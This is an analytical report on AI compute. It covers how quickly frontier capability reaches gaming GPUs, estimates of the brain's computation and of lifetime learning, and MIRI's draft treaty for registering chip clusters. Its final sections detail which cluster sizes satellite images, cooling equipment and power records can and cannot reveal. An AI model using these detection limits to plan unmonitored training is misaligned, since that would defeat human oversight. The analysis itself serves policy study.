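In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this second lag in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. It looked at models with up to about 40 billion parameters, which can fit on an RTX 5090. This card, the successor to the RTX 4090, has 32 GB of memory and costs under $2,500. The best of these models matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

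For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, answered 74% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a frontier model, had scored 75% seven months earlier. Stored at four bits per parameter, EXAONE takes up 16 GB and fits on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

Epoch AI's later scores allow a rough update for 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3), which puts it 10 to 12 months behind the frontier. It also scored about 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released the same month. The frontier has gained about 14 points per year since late 2024, according to Epoch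 AI, so that gap equals about ten months, though the margin of error on the score could shift this estimate by several months either way.

At four bits per parameter, Qwen 3.5 Flash would take up 17.5 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090. Running it at 50 tokens per second takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of Byrnes's estimate for the brain. The model's score comes from the version Alibaba hosts, and compressing the model for a gaming card might lower the score a little. If the lag has stayed the same, a gaming card in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the frontier models from around the start of 2026.

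Osman (2026) expects a longer lag. *The Desktop Frontier* predicts that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models at the time of the talk, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was already four months behind the closed frontier, the total lag would be nearly two years.

### Whether small models will keep improving

K3.1 Pro would have to shrink 58-fold, even from its four-bit size, to fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB. Reductions of this size have happened before. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, an outside estimate because OpenAI never published the number. Google's Gemma 2 came out a year after GPT-4's June 2023 version and scored slightly higher on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It had 27 billion parameters, about 67 times fewer than the estimate for GPT-4. The comparison favors the smaller model because users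 also reward a pleasant style and GPT-4 had more room to improve in other ways.

Some published figures are less reliable. Tunguz, an investor, reports that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o on a programming test fell 450-fold in 23 months. The small model in this comparison, Gemma 4 E4B, has roughly 4 billion parameters, so a 450-fold drop would mean GPT-4o has about 1.8 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's parameter count, and 1.8 trillion is also the estimate for GPT-4, an older model.

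Broader measures also show rapid gains in efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT, finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Neither figure covers memory, and prices also fall because of competition and better chips. If memory requirements also fell sixfold each year, a model as good as K3.1 Pro would fit on an RTX 4090 in a little over two years.

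Small models may benefit less from new methods than large ones. Moonshot reports that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor K2, partly because it uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. A gaming card can't benefit much from more experts, because its memory is full long before its processing power is fully used. Moonshot has also relied on size, and it had the largest open-weight model for nine of the twelve months before K3's release.

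Small models have also improved partly because they are trained on more data, not just because methods are better. Since 2022, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 per year, according to Epoch AI. Recent models use 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 study estimated to be best for a fixed training budget. This makes training less efficient but produces a smaller model that takes less computation to run. Developers can't triple the data every year indefinitely, and each increase probably helps less than the one before.

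Many small models also learn from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. DeepSeek used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in May 2025. Gains from distillation reach gaming cards only after someone has trained a much larger model.

However, small models have improved about as quickly as large ones. In October 2023, Mistral's model with 7 billion parameters scored 18% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek's small model, which is nearly the same size, scored 43 percentage points higher 20 months later. In about the same time, the top score rose 52 points, from GPT-4's 31% to o3's 83%, with the help of much more computation. If new methods worked poorly at small sizes, small models should be falling further behind. The rough estimate of their lag in early 2026 is near the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range, which could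 be a sign of this, but it is still within the range.

Developers can also make a model much better without changing its size. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, and Moonshot improved it without repeating the first and largest stage of training. It did far more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from about 44 to 55 in 99 days, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Small models can be trained in the same way. But K3.1 Pro also writes a lot, using 150 million tokens for the index when the median model uses 87 million. Models that reason at length make up for limited size by taking more time, which suits someone who has only one graphics card and can wait for the answer.

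The evidence that abilities will keep reaching small hardware is stronger than the evidence that they will do so within a year. A model can shrink only so far before it can't hold the knowledge its work requires, and nobody knows how close the best small models are to that limit.

### Chess and other intellectual work

In 2018, Paul Christiano cited chess as a reason to expect that some intellectual work needs very little hardware. A computer can beat any human at chess with what he called "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain", though people used to think that playing chess well took all of a person's intelligence.

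Byrnes made a rough comparison between a chess network and a honeybee's brain. He thinks a network in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, can play better than any human with fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses, at least 20 times as many synapses as the network has parameters.

The comparison is less clear for computation. Carlsmith's method, applied to a billion synapses, gives a bee 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP/s. An AlphaZero-style network applies most of its parameters to each of the 64 squares:

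5 × 10^7 parameters × 64 squares × 2 FLOP = 6 × 10^9 FLOP per position

The network uses about as much computation as a bee's brain when it evaluates one position per second. At a thousand positions per second, it uses 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is well above the bee's range and about twice what Deep Blue used. The network stores less than an insect's brain, but whether it also computes less depends on how many positions it evaluates per second.

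Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he doesn't know how much better. He finds it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would be much better at both than people are.

It therefore matters which kinds of work resemble chess. Chess was easy for computers because its rules are fixed, and a program can check the result by itself and practise millions of times at almost no cost. Formal proofs share all three features, because a computer can check every step. Much programming comes close, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. So does finding security flaws, because an attack either works or fails within seconds. Laboratory science is much less like chess, because experiments take days or months and cost money, and choosing which problem is worth working on is hardly like it.

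Recent progress fits this pattern. AI systems have advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, and K3.1 Pro compares better with its rivals on automatically marked programming tasks than in sessions with users. But these systems are much larger than a chess network. K3.1 Pro has 2,800 times as many parameters as a bee has synapses. It also stores knowledge of languages, law, films and much else, so a system built only for proofs or hacking might be far smaller.

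AI could be dangerous without being human-level. Byrnes stresses the danger of AI creating a pandemic, which would involve laboratory work. A program that breaks into computers needs a narrower set of skills, and it could run on much smaller hardware than human-level AI would need. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that downloadable models can already do some of this work.

### Language models and Byrnes's missing ideas

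Byrnes was "quite confident" in 2023 that building an AI with von Neumann's ability would require important new ideas. He also thought an AI might pass the easier Metaculus test while an AI that could directly threaten humanity's survival would still require a new paradigm.

The record since 2025 is evidence against the first claim. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by 6 points per year, and it rose by 14 per year afterwards. The proofs of open problems are stronger evidence, because new mathematics was a large part of what von Neumann did. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were important ideas, but developers added them to language models instead of replacing those models.

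Byrnes could still reply that these systems don't learn as people do. A person can enter an unfamiliar field and become an expert through years of their own experience, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro by training it in hundreds of separate domains, and had to build practice tasks and check their quality. It reports gains in every domain, but gains in domains Moonshot trained it on don't show that the model could master a new one by itself. A better test would be to give a model a field that didn't exist when its training ended and see how well it learns the field without further help from its developer.

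Language models have also turned out to need less computation than many forecasters expected. The median Metaculus forecast of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to run nearly 19,000 copies of K3.1 Pro at its usual speed, although the model does need a lot of memory.

None of this tests Byrnes's estimate that a gaming PC is enough, because he was describing a kind of AI that nobody has built. But whether he is right that language models won't reach human level affects how much warning governments would get. If language models do reach it, the first ones will probably run in large data centres, and a version that fits on one card might follow a year or two later. If human-level AI instead requires a new and much more efficient learning algorithm, the first system to use it could run on a gaming PC.

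## How much computation learning needs

Anyone who wants to build a human-level AI in secret has to train it as well as run it, unless they can steal a finished one. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child does, a small company could afford the training. Today's largest training runs use hundreds of times more computation than a childhood seems to require, and they still haven't produced an AI that can do everything a person can.

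### One lifetime of computation

A newborn can't design a bridge and an adult engineer can, so the brain does all the learning in between. Multiplying the brain's speed by the length of that period gives its lifetime compute. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, which gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

His full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* used a total of 3 × 10^23 FLOP and estimated that it would cost about $200,000 then and $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $670,000.

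AI companies have already used far more computation than this. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a figure Byrnes takes from Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that is 10^25 FLOP, though the true figure is probably lower because chips rarely work at full speed. The largest training run reported in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a growth rate of 4.5 times per year for the largest runs and forecasts about 3.5 times per year in future. Either rate would give roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026.

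| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes, at 10^24 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | up to 10^25 | up to 10 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Largest reported in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Largest in late 2026, if the trend held | 2 × 10^27 | 2,000 |

GPT-4 could recall more facts than any person but couldn't do an engineer's job, even though its training used 20 times the computation that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a lifetime. Perhaps language models learn less from each operation than brains do, or perhaps the brain does much more than 10^15 FLOP/s. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the newborn's brain.

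### Training compared with a year's work

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that learning to be a competent engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work, because a newborn needs about 20 years to become one. This ratio doesn't depend on the brain's speed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the same ratio at "several hundred million" for AI. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated that figure from language models.

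Current language models fall between these figures. A model needs about three times as much computation to train on a token as to write one, so the ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens the model writes in a year. Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's open-weight models, trained on 40 trillion tokens. If it writes 50 tokens per second without a break:

3 × 4 × 10^13 ÷ (50 × 3.2 × 10^7) = 75,000

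At a typist's pace of 2.7 tokens per second, the ratio is about 1.4 million. For the ratio to reach several hundred million at that pace, a model would need roughly 10^16 training tokens, about 200 times as many as Llama 4 Scout used.

Byrnes points out that if the ratio is only 20 and a gaming PC can run an AGI, people can also train one on ordinary, untraceable hardware. But a PC that can only just run the AGI at human speed would need 20 years to train it. Finishing in a month would take 240 such PCs, and the learning would have to be divisible among them.

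### Why people learn from so little

Byrnes mostly attributes the difference in ratios to different algorithms, but admits he has no great explanation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, offers another explanation, that people die before they can use their brains' full capacity. For a fixed training budget, a language model does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter, the brain, with 10^14 synapses, would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. At ten tokens per second, day and night, that would take six million years. Early humans died of other causes long before they could have benefited from a brain that kept learning for that long, so evolution never produced such long training.

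Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's useful memory is much smaller than its synapse count suggests, and that a rule for language models probably doesn't apply to the cortex. The smaller memory alone doesn't settle the matter, because at his corrected estimate of 100 gigabytes, equivalent to 10^11 one-byte parameters, the same rule still implies about 6,000 years of learning.

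*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026), a reply to Byrnes, also uses the brain's size to explain why people need so little data. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as one of the largest models is rumoured to have parameters. The post relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

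error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were.

However, the formula limits how much size can help. Making N infinite removes the second term but doesn't change the third. With the constants from 2022, an infinitely large model trained on a child's 100 million words would do only as well as a model with about five million parameters and unlimited text. This applies the formula far outside the range Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but it suggests that if a brain were just a huge language model, it couldn't learn to talk from what a child hears.

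A child also learns from seeing, touching and moving. The post estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open training collections contain in text. Byrnes replied that people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the data the brain receives, so the amount of data can't be the main reason people are intelligent.

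Comparisons between people and programs are also often unfair because people bring earlier learning to a new task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise a ladder or a monster by sight. The time players needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already knows how objects move and what pedestrians want. But that knowledge came mostly from childhood, which lifetime compute already includes. Byrnes answers that nobody can give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours.

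The lifetime figure leaves out only what evolution built in. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. The whole genome is about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, which takes up 700 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given newborns anything like a trained language model's store of knowledge. It could still have given them a good way of learning and a set of drives, such as curiosity. These take little space to encode, but finding them may take a very long search.

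### Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she estimated how much computation the brain does and how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much, then allowed for future improvements in algorithms. She was unsure how much training such an AI would need, so she combined several guesses, which she called anchors.

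Her lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Her evolution anchor starts from all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny worms so outnumber other animals that a rough calculation can ignore the rest:

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^16 seconds (a billion years) = 3 × 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's figure was about 10^41, though Astral Codex Ten gives 10^45. Even the lower figure is about 10^14 times the computation used in the biggest training runs of 2026. Either figure would apply only if engineers had to repeat evolution's search at evolution's efficiency, but they design learning algorithms by reasoning and experiment. Cotra gave most weight to guesses between these extremes, based on training a brain-sized network with the methods of the time.

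The combined anchors put the most likely date for such an AI in the 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements of how fast the field had grown, and got 2030.

Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. She based this mainly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Over six years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 5 and the second by about 730. The later forecasts changed because of how quickly developers were approaching the anchors, so they are not new evidence about whether a lifetime's computation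 is enough.

### Checking the claim about one gaming card

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train an AGI from scratch. He says the training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. He bases this on GPT-4, so it comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, even less than 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long different amounts of computation would take on chips running at their full 16-bit speed. The last row includes the hundredfold saving that Byrnes thinks good programming could bring but leaves out of his main estimate.

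| Assumption | FLOP | One RTX 4090 | 1,000 RTX 4090s | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^24 | 190 years | 10 weeks | 3 years |
| 10^14 FLOP/s for 20 years | 6 × 10^22 | 12 years | 4 days | 2.5 months |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | 4 years | 34 hours | 3 weeks |
| 10^12 FLOP/s for 20 years | 6 × 10^20 | 6 weeks | 1 hour | 18 hours |

Byrnes uses a slower speed for the RTX 4090, 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that speed, the time in the second row rises to 24 years on one card or nine days on 1,000 cards, and the time in the third row rises to nearly eight years on one card. Real training runs seldom reach more than about half of a chip's peak speed, which would lengthen all these times further.

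Training on one card would therefore take a very long time unless the hundredfold saving is real. Byrnes says in a footnote that it might take "many months", and that he expects researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks instead. Two weeks on ten H100s comes to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 but only a fifth of his upper estimate for 20 years of a brain's work. He expects this to be enough because people learn inefficiently. For example, they sleep for a third of their lives and spend much of the rest on things an engineer doesn't need to know.

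Fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks also means learning about 500 times faster than a person. Faster chips could provide some of that speedup, but much of it would have to come from many copies learning different things at once and combining the results. Language models already train on many texts in parallel. Nobody knows whether a brain-like system could also learn in parallel, or whether it would have to learn some things in order, such as algebra before calculus.

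*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that training an AGI probably takes at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer chip can provide, because most known ways to learn from less data use more computation. For example, EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, learns a model of each game and practises inside it. After two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it used a great deal of computation for each moment of real play.

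This is good evidence that learning from less data takes more computation, but weaker evidence that AGI needs more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. When a person rehearses a conversation or plays chess in their head, the brain uses the same neurons, so the lifetime total already includes that work. Byrnes says he expects small training runs mainly because of estimates of how much computation the brain does, and less because of data efficiency.

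The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. An RTX 4090 running for a year does about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. A thousand times that is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain does in five lifetimes on Carlsmith's central figure. A thousand H100s could do it in about two months, for about $3.5 million at the price quoted above. If the post's minimum is roughly right, a well-funded startup could afford the training, but a hobbyist could not.

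### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

None of these small figures applies to known methods. Byrnes's figure depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has found, and he cites the human cortex as proof that one exists. The cortex looks much the same throughout, yet it learns vision, language and mathematics. The design for the whole brain fits in the genome, and little of it changed after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With that design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, which evolution had never selected for.

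Byrnes also thinks the cortex can learn by working things out, while language models get most of their ability by imitating people. He sees a sign of this in the deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them and created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not start writing grammatical sentences.

One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answers that people sometimes miss simple ideas for decades, such as putting wheels on suitcases. In 2025 he also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved by then despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

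Another commenter doubted that there is much left to find. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, wrote that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the one behind today's language models, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If so, brains may do better because of their size and experience, and small hardware won't be enough. The genome argument is consistent with both views, because it limits only the length of the algorithm's description, and today's learning algorithms are short too.

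### Weak first versions and the cost of experiments

Even if a very efficient algorithm exists, its first version may be much less efficient. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this argument in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to find a weaker version first, combine it with language models, and make it work by using huge amounts of computation. He thinks someone with a much bigger cluster will have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents will go from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

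Greenblatt's main example is language models. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of how they work, but getting them this far took years of research. Programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go. He estimates that reaching a level far above the best human's at Go takes 30 to 300 times more computation than reaching a skilled human's level.

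He suggests that a new method might at first need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, that is 10^27 FLOP, about half the estimated size of the largest runs in late 2026, so only a few companies could afford it. How long it stayed that expensive would depend on how quickly people improved it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold per year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold fall per year in more recent models, which would shorten the wait to 20 to 30 months.

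Byrnes expects almost no wait, because he thinks a brain-like system will do nothing impressive until all its essential parts are in place, and that getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. Another commenter objected that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part must have been useful on its own. If there are 20 such parts, researchers could have something impressive after finding a few and still need years to find the rest. A third pointed out that someone copying a steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to move until the last piece is in, even though its inventors improved it gradually. That is a fair reply about copying the brain, but researchers can't yet explain a single layer of the cortex, so they will probably have to invent a lot too.

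The history of language models offers some evidence about how much improvement follows a breakthrough. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that, apart from the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He credits much of the other progress to better data and to fitting programs to particular chips. For example, a program called nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, with $73 of training instead of about $43,000. He attributes this 600-fold saving to factors of roughly 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. If researchers usually get close to a method's limits soon after finding it, a new method could become efficient quickly.

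In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested algorithmic improvements one by one. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales the 2025 experiments could account for less than a factor of ten. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The headline rates therefore overstate how much someone with a handful of chips gains from this kind of progress. These scale-dependent changes can also take a lot of computation to discover. Developers took until 2022 to correct a mistaken rule about how to balance model size against data, partly because finding the mistake required many very large training runs.

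A new learning algorithm might be easier to study if a full training run takes only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, because researchers could try many variations. Byrnes expects them to do most of their work on toy versions that need far less computation. But 1,000 full-length experiments would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took. Ten H100s would need more than 60 years for that, while 1,000 H100s would need about eight months. The group that discovers the algorithm might therefore need a data centre, but once it publishes the method, anyone else would need only enough chips for one run.

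## How small a group of chips monitoring can find

Governments can stop a secret training run only if they know where the chips are. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, equals 0.01 to 100 H100-equivalents, and the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s equals one H100. People who design monitoring schemes don't expect to reliably find groups of chips that small.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of one such scheme from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The researchers propose a treaty against building superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are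 unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

| H100-equivalents | What has that size | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | One RTX 4090, enough for an AGI according to Byrnes | Authorities would not try |
| 1 | Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain | Authorities would not try |
| 17 | Cannell's hundred RTX 4090s | Poor |
| 100 | The top of Carlsmith's range | Poor |
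| 1,250 | H100s that can store 10^14 synapses at one byte each | Unclear |
| 10,000 | A 10-megawatt data centre | Fairly good |
| 100,000 | The highest estimate from networks that imitate the retina | Very good |

Monitors would therefore find it hard to detect a machine with the brain's arithmetic speed, even if that speed is at the top of Carlsmith's range. They would have a better chance if Cannell is right that an efficient AI has to store every synapse. They could count on finding the machine only if the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely, or if AI is much less efficient than the brain.

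### MIRI's limits and the reasons for them

The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join. It sets four limits:

- Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents must register them and keep them in monitored facilities.
- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
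- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

People could go on using existing models, and regulators could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

MIRI would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation goes into it. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence either. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the limit on computation should be low.

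The ban therefore starts a little below the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong open-weight model from early 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI admits that this is a gamble, because 10^24 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence even with the methods and data available when the treaty starts.

The threshold for approval, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale with 2025 methods seemed harmless. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say regulators might need to lower the limit from 16 chips to eight, but the lower the limit, the more clusters inspectors would have to find. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

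The timetable reflects this difficulty. The treaty gives each country 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix sets a slower schedule. Countries would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over the next two years, except for single H100s, whose registration date is listed as "never".

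A limit of 16 chips may still seem far too strict. The largest training run reported in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 2,000 years to do that much computation. Even if better methods reduced the computation tenfold, 64 H100s would need 50 years, so a limit of 64 might look safe for a halt lasting several decades.

That reasoning assumes that only models beyond the 2025 frontier are dangerous, and that training becomes only ten times as efficient during the halt. If the computation needed falls threefold per year, as Ho and colleagues found, it would drop from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in less than six years. At MIRI's more recent estimate of 16- to 60-fold per year, the same drop would take about two years. A limit of 64 chips is therefore safe only if governments can also slow research that makes training more efficient.

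The brain estimates suggest that the treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100s may be too high. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to take a couple of weeks to train on about ten H100s, and the treaty wouldn't require a cluster of that size to be registered.

### How long a small cluster would take

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so small a cluster would take a very long time to reach the ban. If the chips run at half their peak 16-bit speed, the calculation is:

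- Speed: 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- Time for 10^24 FLOP: 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or four years
- Time for 10^23 FLOP: about five months
- Time for 10^22 FLOP: about two weeks

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, including two years for 10^24 FLOP, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. MIRI points out that even a two-year training run would be unprecedented, and that someone might notice it.

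Larger clusters would take much less time. The last column uses the estimated size of the largest training run in late 2026:

| H100s at half speed | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years | 8,000 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 8 months | 1,300 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks | 130 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days | 13 years |
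| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 34 minutes | 6 hours | 15 months |

Monitoring looks promising if dangerous AI requires training runs as large as today's biggest. A company would need about 130,000 H100s to finish such a run within a year, and a cluster that large is hard to miss.

Monitoring looks much less promising if an AI can learn as efficiently as a person. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, which happens to equal the treaty's limit on training, although MIRI based that limit on existing models. A thousand H100s could do that in about three weeks, and monitors might not find them. Byrnes's lower figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s about a month. The treaty would require approval for such a run, but inspectors would have no reliable way to detect an unapproved one.

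Estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain, and monitoring would be easier if the higher ones are right. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of learning takes 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would need about eight months for that, so monitors would have a large group of chips to look for and months to find it.

### Where the figure of 10,000 chips comes from

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the size at which a group of chips becomes too small for monitoring to find. They compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that governments would have to supervise the chips they know about, track new chips, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because a smaller group of chips can be kept in a more ordinary-looking building, and inspectors then have more similar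 buildings to check.

They estimate that this search works for groups as small as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide them. That many chips and the rest of their servers draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Data centres that use this much power usually have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out in satellite images.

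At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the building has no distinctive equipment outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this with a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence for a limit at exactly 10 megawatts, because the largest of the four drew only 3.2 megawatts. The program might have found a 6-megawatt data centre if the sample had included one.

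Electricity records also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts. Sites near 0.1 megawatts are much harder to pick out because many other businesses use that much power around the clock.

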